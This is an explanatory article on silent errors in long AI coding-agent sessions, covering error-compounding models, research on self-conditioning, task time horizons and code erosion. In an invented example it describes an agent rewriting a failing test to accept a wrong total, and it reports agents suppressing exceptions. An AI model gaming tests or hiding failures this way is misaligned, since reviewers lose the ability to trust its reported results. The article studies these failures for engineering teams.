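# Long AI coding sessions, silent errors and the limits of human code review

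## What a long coding session is and what makes an error silent

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to change software. The model reads files, edits code and runs commands until it reaches a goal a person has set. One continuous run is called an agentic session. A session may only fix a typo, or it can take hundreds of steps and end in a change of several thousand lines, which a person then has to approve or reject. Some of the agent's mistakes crash the program or make a test fail, and the agent usually fixes those within minutes. Silent errors do neither, and the agent builds its later work on top of them.

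### From a request to merged code

A language model takes in text and produces text, and a surrounding program turns it into an agent. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of available actions, such as opening a file, replacing lines or running a command. The model replies with an action. The program carries it out, adds the result to the text and sends the whole text back to the model, which picks the next action. This cycle repeats until the model replies with a closing message instead. A step is one action and its result, and a turn is one user request and everything the agent does in response.

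During a session, the model works only from that growing text. Its context window limits how much text it can take into account at once, measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. When a session nears the limit, the surrounding program can replace the earlier history with a summary so that work can continue. This is called compaction, and it inevitably leaves out some of the history.

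Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each request set off around 10 actions on average, sometimes over 100. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 40 actions for an ordinary session, which suggests that sessions with several hundred are rare. But the analysis covers only interactive use, with a person at the keyboard. Anthropic says non-interactive use makes up a substantial share of activity, and it probably includes many of the longest runs.

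In an invented example, an online shop wants a button that downloads the month's orders as a spreadsheet. A developer types the request and adds that the file must not include customers' email addresses. The agent searches the project for the code that handles orders, reads five files, writes an export function, adds the button, writes a test and runs the whole test suite. Two tests fail, so the agent makes edits and runs them again. After thirty-odd steps, all the tests pass and the agent reports that it has finished. The developer tries the button and asks for the customer's name in each row, which takes the agent another twenty steps.

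The session produces a diff, the set of lines added, removed or altered, which might be 400 lines across nine files. The developer submits it as a pull request (PR), a proposal to bring the diff into the shared code. A server runs the tests again. A colleague reads the diff, perhaps writes some comments, and approves it. Somebody then merges it, and the rest of the team builds on it.

The colleague sees the diff but normally not the fifty steps that led to it. In Anthropic's sample, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take) but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. So the AI made most of the small choices in those 400 lines, and the developer may also be reading them for the first time.

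### Loud errors and silent ones

A silent error is a fault that triggers no failed test, crash or warning when the agent makes it. An example of a loud error is a call to `get_order` when the project names the function `fetch_order`. The next run stops with an error message that gives the file and line, and the agent corrects the name in a step or two.

The agent can fix loud errors because the loop returns them to it as text, but it gets no such signal from silent errors. The errors left when a person opens the diff will therefore be mostly silent, which makes passing every test weaker evidence than it looks. Whether an error is silent depends on the project as much as on the fault. A wrong order total, for example, is silent unless a test checks totals.

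Three things could go wrong in the shop's export without anyone hearing of it.

**An exception caught and ignored.** An exception is the signal a program raises when an operation fails. The export needs exchange rates from an outside service, and the service sometimes times out. The agent writes:

```python
for order in orders:
    try:
        rate = exchange_rate(order.currency)
        rows.append(make_row(order, rate))
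    except Exception:
        pass
```

The last two lines make the program carry on as if nothing had happened. Each time the service fails, the program leaves one order out of the file. The file still downloads and opens, but it understates the month's revenue.

**A test rewritten to match wrong behaviour.** While building the export, the agent moves the calculation of order totals into a shared function and leaves out refunds. An older test now fails: it covers an order of 100 with a refund of 20, and the total comes out as 100 where it should be 80. The right repair is in the function. The agent repairs the test:

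```diff
- assert order_total(refunded_order) == 80
+ assert order_total(refunded_order) == 100
```

This fault was obvious for exactly one step. It is also a regression, the loss of behaviour that worked before a change. The evidence is in the diff, as one changed number among 400 lines.

**An agent can drop a constraint that was stated early in the session.** Suppose a developer starts by telling the agent to keep email addresses out of the output. The session is later compacted, and the summary omits this rule. When the developer then asks for customer names, the agent copies the whole customer record into each row, including the email address. No test fails, because nobody wrote one for the rule. The colleague who reviews the change never saw the rule, so they can't check the code against it.

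Silent errors become harder to fix over time. Once other code relies on the shared totals function, correcting it means finding everything that has been adapted to the wrong number. The same thing happens within a single session. *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?*, a Stack Overflow article sponsored and written by the code-review company CodeRabbit, describes small missteps compounding over an agent's run until they are part of the finished code. CodeRabbit sells a remedy for this problem, so its account deserves some caution, but the mechanism is hard to dispute.

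### Nine failure patterns from real applications

Researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab built more than 15 applications with five tools (Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit) by "vibe coding", which means asking for features in plain language without reading the code. They recorded every failure, from cosmetic flaws to crashes, and sorted the hundreds they found into nine patterns.

DAPLab calls vibe coding bugs silent in general and doesn't divide the nine into silent and loud. The right-hand column below shows whether the example in each row is silent or loud by the definition above.

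| Pattern | DAPLab's example | Does anything raise an alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation and interface mismatch | A calendar shows its days in one vertical line instead of a grid | No, but anyone who opens the page sees it |
| State management | A user drags a task down a to-do list and the list ends up in the wrong order | No, but a user who tries it will notice |
| Business logic mismatch | A discount applies to the wrong amount | No: silent |
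| Data management | The code looks up a ticket with the wrong one of two identifiers | Usually yes, when the lookup runs and fails |
| External services | A summary feature runs on a made-up access key, and the user gets a stock sentence | No: the stock sentence covers the failure |
| Security | Ordinary users receive answers drawn from a private administrators' codebase | No: silent |
| Repeated code | Two functions each hold their own copy of the same setup code | No: nothing is wrong until one copy changes |
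| Codebase awareness and refactoring | The agent writes out a standard algorithm by hand although a library exists | No; a breaking edit elsewhere is loud only if a test covers it |
| Exception and error handling | An error goes to the developer console while the screen stays on "Generating…" | Only in the console, where such users rarely look |

The discount example shows how a fault can get past a test. The rule is 10% off the whole cart when the order comes to more than $40, but the agent takes 10% off each item that costs more than $40. For a cart with a single $50 item, both versions give $45, so a test with that cart passes. With two items at $30 each, the correct price is $54 and the agent's version gives $60. Only somebody who has the rule in mind will think of trying the second cart. CodeRabbit compared pull requests from 470 open GitHub repositories and reports 75% more logic and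 correctness errors in pull requests with signs of AI authorship than in human ones. It considers this type of error the easiest to overlook in review, because the code looks reasonable until one traces it through.

Unlike the other items on the list, error handling can turn a visible fault into a silent one. In the example with the made-up access key, the call to the outside service failed, and an error message would have exposed the problem on the first click. DAPLab found that agents repeatedly suppressed errors in this way, and attributes this to a preference for code that runs over code that is correct. When such a bug eventually surfaces, its root cause is hard to isolate.

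DAPLab's catalogue is good evidence that these kinds of failure occur, but it doesn't show how often, because it records only whether each pattern appeared in each tool. The tests date from November 2025, and two of the five tools used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. The lab also overstates the contrast with traditional bugs when it describes them as visible. Human programmers were writing incorrect discount rules that caused no crash long before agents existed.

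### How much code this concerns

Agents now write most of the code at the companies that build the models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines the company merged into production in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because its method misses some of Claude's lines and because the remainder includes automatically generated code that no person typed.

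In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic reported that Claude accounted for more than 90% of contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The ten-point difference from the earlier figure should not be read as a rise over the summer. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that Anthropic does not define a "contribution" in the prospectus and concedes there that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics.

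Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in *Cloud Next '26* (2026) that 75% of the company's new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers" in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn. By October he had lost interest in the measure because, he said, AI now influences nearly every line. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes' is the wrong question* reports that he instead cited the four weeks after the launch of Argon, Google's newest model, when engineers submitted 30% more changes and reversed a third fewer. The drop in reversals is encouraging but limited evidence, because engineers reverse a change when they have noticed something wrong with it, and a silent error may take longer than four weeks to come to light.

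These figures come from two companies reporting on themselves, and both sell the tools in question. The shares reported elsewhere are lower, but also older. Fortune (2026) cites about 30% at Microsoft in April 2025, and a study in *Science* that attributed about 29% of Python functions from the United States on GitHub to AI. In a survey by Sonar, a maker of code-checking tools, 1,149 technology professionals said AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of their 2025 code, as EconoTimes reported in *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Nobody has a reliable figure for the industry as a whole. At Anthropic, the volume of code has grown enough that the company names human code review as a new bottleneck.

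### What review is for besides finding defects

Code review catches bugs, which is the purpose people mention first and the one most measurements capture, but it also spreads knowledge. When a person writes a change and a colleague reads it, at least two people on the team understand it and can repair it later. When an agent writes the change, the reviewer may be the only person who understands it, or nobody may if the reviewer skimmed. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic quotes an employee who describes days "where everything breaks and I don't understand why".

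Reviewers also protect the readability of the code. Anthropic defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. A reviewer who cannot follow a function has found a problem even if the function is correct. Reviewers also consider whether the change should exist in this form. The hand-written algorithm in DAPLab's catalogue may compute the right answer every time, but a colleague who knows the library would still send it back because the team would have to maintain the extra code for years.

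Approval also determines who is responsible for a change. The approver accepts it on behalf of the team, and others can go to them if it causes problems. This only works if the approver has read enough of the change to answer for it.

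## Estimating how many errors a session of a given length leaves

The number of errors in the diff at the end of a session depends on how often a step leaves an error, how many errors the agent repairs before it finishes, and whether errors already in the code cause new ones. A few short formulas cover these cases. The example inputs are all assumed, and a team can substitute its own figures.

### Independent errors

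Suppose each step leaves an uncorrected error with probability q, no matter what happened earlier. After n steps, the average number of errors is qn. The chance that there are none is (1 − q)^n, since all n steps have to avoid leaving one.

If we assume q is 1%, a 100-step session leaves 1 error on average. It leaves none 37% of the time, exactly one 37% of the time, and two or more 26% of the time. A 400-step session leaves 4 errors on average, and only 2% of such sessions leave none. The shop's export took about fifty steps, so there is roughly a 60% chance that the diff its reviewer sees has no errors. If the session were eight times as long, the reviewer should assume the diff contains at least one.

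Agents also go back and fix errors. If the agent repairs half of the errors that would otherwise remain, q falls to 0.5%. Then 61% of 100-step sessions and 13% of 400-step sessions are clean.

### Errors that cause further errors

The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful for code. If the agent in the shop example then adds a monthly summary and a tax report, both will be wrong because they will use the totals function that ignores refunds. The agent may also make the same kind of mistake again, because its earlier output is part of the text it works from.

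To allow for this, let each standing error raise the chance of a new error at every later step by an amount a. If E is the expected number of errors so far, the next step adds q + aE. Starting from zero and repeating this for n steps gives an expected total of

(q/a) × ((1 + a)^n − 1)

The total grows like a savings account with q as the regular deposit and a as the interest rate. With q still at 1% and a at an assumed 0.5%, the total after 100 steps is 1.3 errors, only slightly more than the 1 error without feedback. After 400 steps it is 12.7 errors, compared with 4 without feedback, and the chance of a new error at each step has risen from 1% to about 7%.

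| Assumptions | Errors after 100 steps | Clean sessions | Errors after 400 steps | Clean sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1%, independent errors | 1.0 | 37% | 4.0 | 2% |
| The same, half of them repaired | 0.5 | 61% | 2.0 | 13% |
| q = 1%, feedback a = 0.5% | 1.3 | 37% | 12.7 | 2% |
| The same, half of them repaired at once | 0.6 | 61% | 3.4 | 13% |

In the last row, the agent repairs errors before they can cause others. This cuts the 400-step total by almost three quarters, whereas the same repair rate only halves the total without feedback.

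Feedback doesn't change the share of sessions with no errors, because it starts only after the first error. It adds errors to the other sessions, and it adds far more to some than to others, largely depending on how early the first error comes. With these inputs, about one 400-step session in five would still end with four errors or fewer, and about one in twenty would end with thirty or more.

Session length does harm of its own only if a is above zero. With independent errors, four sessions of 100 steps leave as many errors as one session of 400. With feedback, the four sessions leave 5.2 errors in total and the single session leaves 12.7, provided that each new session starts free of the old errors' influence.

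### An experiment with falsified histories

The best direct evidence for feedback comes from a test of simple addition. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure is a failure to carry out known instructions.

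The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even when that total was already wrong. Otherwise, one mistake would have made every later turn count as wrong, and they could not have told whether the model was making new mistakes.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet the best model in this first test, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce that result, but the model's accuracy fell as the turns went on.

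The cause could have been the growing length of the text or the model's own mistakes accumulating in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The history was the same length in every condition, so only the errors in it could explain a difference in accuracy.

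Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is the known loss of accuracy in long contexts. As the researchers raised the share of wrong answers in the history, accuracy at turn 100 kept falling. They call this effect self-conditioning. Their explanation is that training teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

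Length alone reduced accuracy less in larger models. The three biggest, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each have more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and were close to perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. Their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, so greater size did not eliminate self-conditioning.

Reasoning models, which write out a long private chain of thought before answering, behaved differently. With this mode on, the Qwen3 models kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 at every error rate, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right and weakened the habit of continuing the text. Another possible explanation is that the program deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works through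 each turn afresh. The researchers read the reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers.

Asking an ordinary model to think step by step did not remove the effect. Asking models to recheck the previous total each time helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks were so long that they ran out of context. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, but in this task nothing older than the last total matters, which is true of few coding tasks.

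Current coding agents generally run on reasoning models, so this part of the feedback may be small for them. There are two reasons not to set a to zero. The falsified-history test covered only one family of reasoning models, and those models avoided the effect by not looking back at the history. A coding agent can't do that, because it must read the code it wrote earlier and build on it. If the totals function ignores refunds, the agent can produce a wrong tax report even when its reasoning about the report is correct.

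Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic work. They read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that a similar pattern appeared in about 20% of the failures in GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). This is much weaker evidence, since they were looking for agents that repeated earlier mistakes, and an agent may do that simply because it never knew how to do the task.

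### Telling ordinary compounding from a further penalty

Agents fail more often on long tasks, but long tasks have more places to fail, and their individual parts may also be harder. The higher failure rate alone therefore doesn't show feedback, where earlier work makes later work more difficult. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to separate feedback from the other two explanations.

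To predict how often an agent will complete a long task, an evaluator divides the task into stages, each with its own test for success. The evaluator runs the agent on each stage separately, from a clean starting point where the earlier stages are already done correctly, and multiplies the success rates to get the predicted rate for the whole task. The same agent then does the whole task in one go, which gives the observed rate. Peng and colleagues define the horizon residual as the natural logarithm of the predicted rate divided by the observed rate.

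In their hypothetical example, an agent that succeeds at each of four repairs 80% of the time should complete all four 41% of the time, since 0.8^4 is 0.41. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, its success rate is about a quarter of the predicted rate, and the residual is 1.41. A residual of zero would mean that ordinary compounding explains the whole decline. The residual can also be negative, for instance if the agent repairs mistakes during the long run that would have counted as failures when the stages were run separately.

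A positive residual is a reason to look further, but it doesn't identify a cause. The clean starting points may make the separate stages too easy, either because they reveal how to divide up the work or because each stage gets its own budget of time and attempts. The stage with the largest shortfall also isn't always the one where the error occurred, since an error from the first stage may do no damage until the third.

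Peng and colleagues took no measurements themselves. They reviewed existing benchmarks and found none that carries out the full comparison, but two come close.

ChainSWE contains 304 bugs from 54 software projects, arranged in 100 chains. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from a correct version of the code, and 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier changes. Of 663 failures on later bugs in a chain, 318 were on bugs that the same systems had fixed when starting from the correct version. Some of those 318 failures may be due to chance, since an agent can fix a bug in one attempt and fail in the next. Others may have happened because an earlier bug was still there, which is easier to notice than a silent error. But chance is unlikely to explain a drop of 22 percentage points in chains that average only three bugs, and this drop is the best evidence here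 that a is above zero for code.

In SWE-Milestone, agents worked through 98 milestones in seven projects. They scored about 80% or more when each milestone started from a prepared version of the code, but the best score for continuous work was 38.03%. Compounding failures could explain much of this gap, since five dependent milestones at 80% each would bring the success rate down to 33%, but nobody has calculated how much.

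The number of steps is also a crude measure of length. Peng and colleagues contrast a hundred independent renamings with a change that runs from the database through storage and the programming interface to the client. The renamings take more steps, but an error in one does not harm the others, whereas each stage of the second change builds on the one before. In the formula, a would be close to zero for the renamings and much larger for the second change. An agent that keeps extending the same code can also make it harder to work with, which would make a even larger.

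*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) supports this with an experiment on nine models. Success fell as tasks grew longer wherever the task was not trivial for the model. For every model, it fell fastest in the type of task where one misapplied edit near the start invalidates everything after it. The structure of the task mattered almost as much as the ability of the model. It therefore helps to consider, before letting an agent run for 400 steps, how many of them will depend on the first fifty.

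### Agents are getting better at long tasks

This may be too pessimistic about current models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the research organisation METR compared failed runs of a 2023 version of GPT-4 with those of a newer model. It reports that newer models adapt to their mistakes much better, while older ones tended to repeat an action that had already failed.

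METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an agent is predicted to complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a human expert would need. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80%. The choice of success rate therefore changes the horizon by a factor of at least five.

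METR published a newer assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report from the news site The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal adds that the models still fall short of people on open-ended work that requires judgment.

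These figures are less exact than they look, though the direction of progress is clear. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 came with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so METR had few tasks difficult enough to establish the upper limit of its ability.

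Small gains in accuracy per step let an agent complete much longer tasks. Sinha and colleagues show that, with independent errors and no repair, an agent's chance of getting every step right falls to 50% after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, where p is the chance of getting a single step right. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. In the earlier example, cutting q from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the average number of errors after 400 independent steps from 4 to 0.4 and leave 67% of sessions with no errors.

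But people give better agents longer jobs. Suppose q halves and sessions double from 400 steps to 800. If errors are independent, the average stays at 4. With feedback at 0.5%, it rises from 12.7 to 53, because existing errors have twice as many steps to cause new ones. It stays at 12.7 only if a halves as well, and progress in completing tasks doesn't show whether a is falling.

Better repair may also miss the errors that matter most to a reviewer. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 5% of its steps, and four out of five of these mistakes are loud. If it fixes all the loud ones, silent mistakes remain in 1% of its steps. Reading error messages twice as fast would not lower that rate. To lower it, the agent has to look for mistakes that nothing has flagged, or avoid making them.

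### Whether the risk of failure rises during a task

METR's data have prompted a more specific argument about long sessions. It uses the idea of hazard, which engineers who study how machines wear out define as the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. If an agent's errors lead to more errors, we would expect its hazard to rise as they pile up.

Ord (2025) found in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a constant hazard fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve. The formula is the same as the one for independent errors, with minutes of human working time in place of steps. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, which is its 50% horizon. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete a quarter of all two-day tasks.

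The model also predicts how short a task must be for high reliability. The horizon at 80% success is about a third of the one at 50%, and the horizon at 99% is about a seventieth. For a half-life of 16 hours, the predicted horizon is roughly 5 hours at 80% success and 14 minutes at 99%. Claude Mythos Preview's measured 80% horizon is 3 hours and 6 minutes, well below the prediction.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard and accepted a reanalysis that allowed the hazard to change over time. The reanalysis describes the change with a single number, the shape, which is 1 for a constant hazard, below 1 for a falling one and above 1 for a rising one. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. On this view, the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the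 next hour.

That conclusion has a flaw, which Ord himself had mentioned in a 2025 footnote. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure per minute, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. At the start, the average risk is 5.5% per minute. After half an hour, 74% of the easy runs are still going but only 4% of the hard ones. The average risk among the remaining runs has fallen to about 1.5% because most of the hard runs have failed, even though no task has become safer.

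Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this problem affects horizon curves in general. A curve that appears to show a falling hazard could come from tasks whose hazard is constant or even rising. More data of the same kind would not help, but repeated attempts at the same task can help.

If the hazard is constant within each task, the chance that two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one attempt at a two-hour task succeeds. This holds even if tasks differ in difficulty, as long as the mix of difficulty is the same at both lengths. If the hazard rises during a task, the two-hour attempt is less likely to succeed, because the hazard is higher in its second hour than in its first.

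Zhao applied this idea to two releases of METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older release, the comparison suggested a rising hazard for the five most capable models. The newer release is less clear, as only three of the five leading models that Zhao could test in the same way showed this pattern. In a separate check limited to tasks with measured rather than estimated human times, none of the ten leading models clearly showed a rising hazard.

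The positive result is too weak to build much on. The paper is a preprint by a single author, who discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code, and the data can't confirm several of its assumptions. Zhao also notes that the pattern could have another explanation, since the difficulty of tasks for an agent may simply grow faster than the time they take a human. The negative result is more useful because it means that someone watching a session that has gone well for three hours has no good evidence that the fourth will be safer.

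### What a passing score leaves out

Time horizons are based on whether runs pass or fail a check, so a run with only silent errors counts as a pass. A benchmark that used the shop's own tests would record the export as a success even though it included email addresses.

A success rate is therefore closer to an upper limit on the share of error-free sessions than an estimate of it. If 80% of runs pass and the check doesn't reject correct work, at most 80% of runs are free of error. How far the true share falls below 80% depends on how thorough the check is. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which an AI judge disagreed with the automatic verdict in 1.4% of cases when people had written the tests for the purpose, and in 32.4% when the benchmark had taken its tests from existing pull requests.

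The pass rate also doesn't measure how many errors a run contains, since a run with one fatal mistake and a run with thirty both count as a single failure. In the simple model above, the parameter a affects the number of errors in a bad session but not the share of clean sessions, so we can infer little about feedback from progress on time horizons.

METR's tasks are also easier to check than much real work. Lee describes them as well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, whereas workplace tasks depend on other tasks and their goals may shift. Silent errors are more likely in those workplace conditions. For example, if somebody changes a requirement in the second hour, a function written in the first hour can still follow the old one. Work on a benchmark also ends when it is scored, so nobody builds on the result and finds the fault a month later.

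A team that wants a value for q has to count errors in its own sessions. It could pick ten finished sessions of about 100 steps, have somebody check them far more closely than in an ordinary review, and divide the number of errors by the number of steps. Ten errors in 1,000 steps would give an estimate of 1% for q, though with so few errors the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Any errors the checker missed would make the estimate too low.

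Repeating this for longer sessions gives a first indication of feedback. With the inputs assumed above, a 100-step session leaves 1.3 errors per 100 steps, and a 400-step session leaves 3.2 per 100 steps. A modest sample would reveal a difference of that size, but the team should compare similar kinds of work. If it saves its hardest jobs for the longest sessions, the error rate will rise with length even when a is zero.

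## How code gets worse when an agent keeps extending it

Ending a session clears the conversation but leaves the files. The agent's early decisions, such as where order totals are calculated or how the export picks its columns, remain in the code, and the next change has to fit around them. Unlike self-conditioning, which works through the text in the model's context, this second effect works through the code, so it would occur even if a different model handled every request.

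A reasonable early choice can still cause problems later. Suppose the agent answers the first request by writing the shop's export as one function that produces a spreadsheet. Then the shop asks for a PDF version, a filter by country, and an option for the accountant that leaves out customer names. Each time, the quickest edit is another `if` inside the same function. The rule about email addresses now has to hold on eight paths through that function, and a test that runs one of them leaves seven unchecked.

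### Agents that inherit their own code

Most coding benchmarks can't detect this, because they give the agent a complete specification and score the result once. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has 36 problems that grow in stages called checkpoints, with three to eight per problem and 196 in total. The agent starts the first checkpoint with an empty directory. At each later one, it gets the new requirements and the directory it left behind, but not the conversation in which it wrote the code. Earlier work can therefore cause harm only through the files.

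In one of the problems, the agent builds a command-line tool for searching source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool only has to find exact text and simple patterns in Python files. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searching by code structure, the fourth adds automatic corrections, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. If the agent scatters Python-specific logic through its first version, it has to rewrite the code at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

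The specifications describe only what the program must do when run. They don't prescribe any functions, and the agent never sees the tests, because prescribed functions or visible tests could reveal a good design. Some tests cover the core behaviour that the specification states or shows. Others cover error handling and less obvious cases, and regression tests repeat all the tests from earlier checkpoints. The agent solves a checkpoint in the strict sense only if every test passes.

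### Measuring erosion and verbosity

Passing tests reveals little about how hard the code will be to extend, so Orlanski and colleagues also measured its structure. Their first measure, erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. It builds on cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly one plus the number of branching points such as `if` statements and loops. Each function f gets a mass from its complexity and its source lines of code (SLOC):

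mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

Doubling the complexity doubles the mass, while doubling the length adds only 41%. Erosion is then

erosion = (total mass of functions with CC above 10) / (total mass of all functions)

The table applies this to an invented version of the shop's export. The agent has to add a country filter and PDF output, which together need six more branching points. It can put them into the existing function or write a new function for each. For simplicity, the last column ignores the lines that call the new functions.

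| Function | Mass before | Mass if the agent extends the export | Mass if the agent adds two functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| `export_orders` | 8 × √36 = 48 | 14 × √64 = 112 | 48 |
| `order_total` | 4 × √16 = 16 | 16 | 16 |
| `make_row` | 3 × √16 = 12 | 12 | 12 |
| `send_file` | 2 × √4 = 4 | 4 | 4 |
| `filter_by_country` | – | – | 4 × √16 = 16 |
| `render_pdf` | – | – | 4 × √16 = 16 |
| Total | 80 | 144 | 112 |
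| Erosion | 0 | 112/144 = 0.78 | 0 |

Both versions could pass the same tests. The measure's sharp cut-off is a weakness, because a single edit can change the figure a lot in a small program. If `export_orders` had 64 lines and a complexity of 10, erosion would be zero, and adding one more `if` would raise it to 0.73.

The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are wasteful or copied:

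verbosity = (lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code) / (all lines)

Verbosity is the share of a program's lines that are wasteful or copied. The researchers wrote 137 rules to recognise wasteful patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once. A line that is both wasteful and copied counts once. If a 200-line program has 50 wasteful lines and 40 copied ones, and 10 lines are both, its verbosity is 80/200, or 0.40.

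### What happened from the first checkpoint to the last

Fifteen models worked through the problems with a prompt whose only requirement was a correct solution. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed every test at 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%). Every agent failed at least one test on every problem.

The strict score is unforgiving, because one mistake at the second checkpoint fails every later checkpoint until the agent repairs it. Without the regression tests, GPT-5.5 solved 28.1%. On the core tests alone, the best result was 67.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. (The paper's text credits this to Opus 4.5, but its table gives that model 57.7%.)

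The core pass rate across all models fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last. Core tests cover only the current checkpoint's requirements, so the drop doesn't come from counting old mistakes again. The pass rate on the less obvious functionality tests fell much less, from 62.7% to 57.7%. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled.

Erosion rose in 77% of the trajectories (each trajectory is one agent's path through one problem), and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Some of that increase is inevitable when a program grows, but the average complexity of each program's most complex function also rose, from 27.5 to 69.

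A clear example is Claude Opus 4.7's code for a problem called forge, a command-line tool for managing computing resources. The `main()` function began with 38 lines and a complexity of 13, and used a standard library to read the user's options. By the eighth checkpoint, the agent had replaced the library call with a hand-written loop. The loop repeated the same two branches for each of seven options, one for each way of typing the option, without using a helper function. `main()` had grown to 240 lines and a complexity of 92, so its mass had increased almost eighteenfold.

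Nearly all the growth in verbosity came from duplicated code. The duplicated share of the code rose by 96% over the checkpoints, while the density of wasteful patterns rose by 0.3%.

### Human projects decay too

To test whether software generally gets worse in this way, Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each.

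| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Growth in verbosity per checkpoint or sampled commit | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Growth in erosion per checkpoint or sampled commit | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The difference in level between agent and human code is convincing. It doesn't depend on comparing agents with famous projects, since hobby repositories with fewer than 100 GitHub stars had an average erosion of 0.33, and the most popular repositories averaged 0.37. The difference in how fast the code got worse is harder to interpret. A checkpoint adds a batch of features to a small program, while the gap between two sampled commits might be one afternoon's edit or a year of work. The human sample also includes only repositories that people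 still maintain, so it may exclude projects that became too messy to continue. Verbosity rose in human projects almost as often as in the agents' programs, though by less each time.

The comparison shows an association between who wrote the code and how it looks. Measurements of complexity in real projects after they adopted AI tools are more direct evidence of what agents change, and are covered in the section on checking merged code.

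### Asking for cleaner code

Orlanski and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, asking for better code, with two prompts on three OpenAI models. An "anti-slop" prompt told the agent to avoid giant functions, heavy nesting, abnormal error handling and similar faults. A "plan-first" prompt told it to plan, write a simple solution, make it correct and then clean it up.

The anti-slop prompt lowered average erosion from 0.64 to 0.42 for GPT-5.3 Codex, from 0.51 to 0.28 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.49 to 0.21 for GPT-5.5. These reductions of 34% to 57% exceed the "up to a third" in the paper's abstract. Verbosity fell by roughly 30%. But the prompts had little effect on the rate of decline. Quality still worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, and only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended with cleaner code than it started with.

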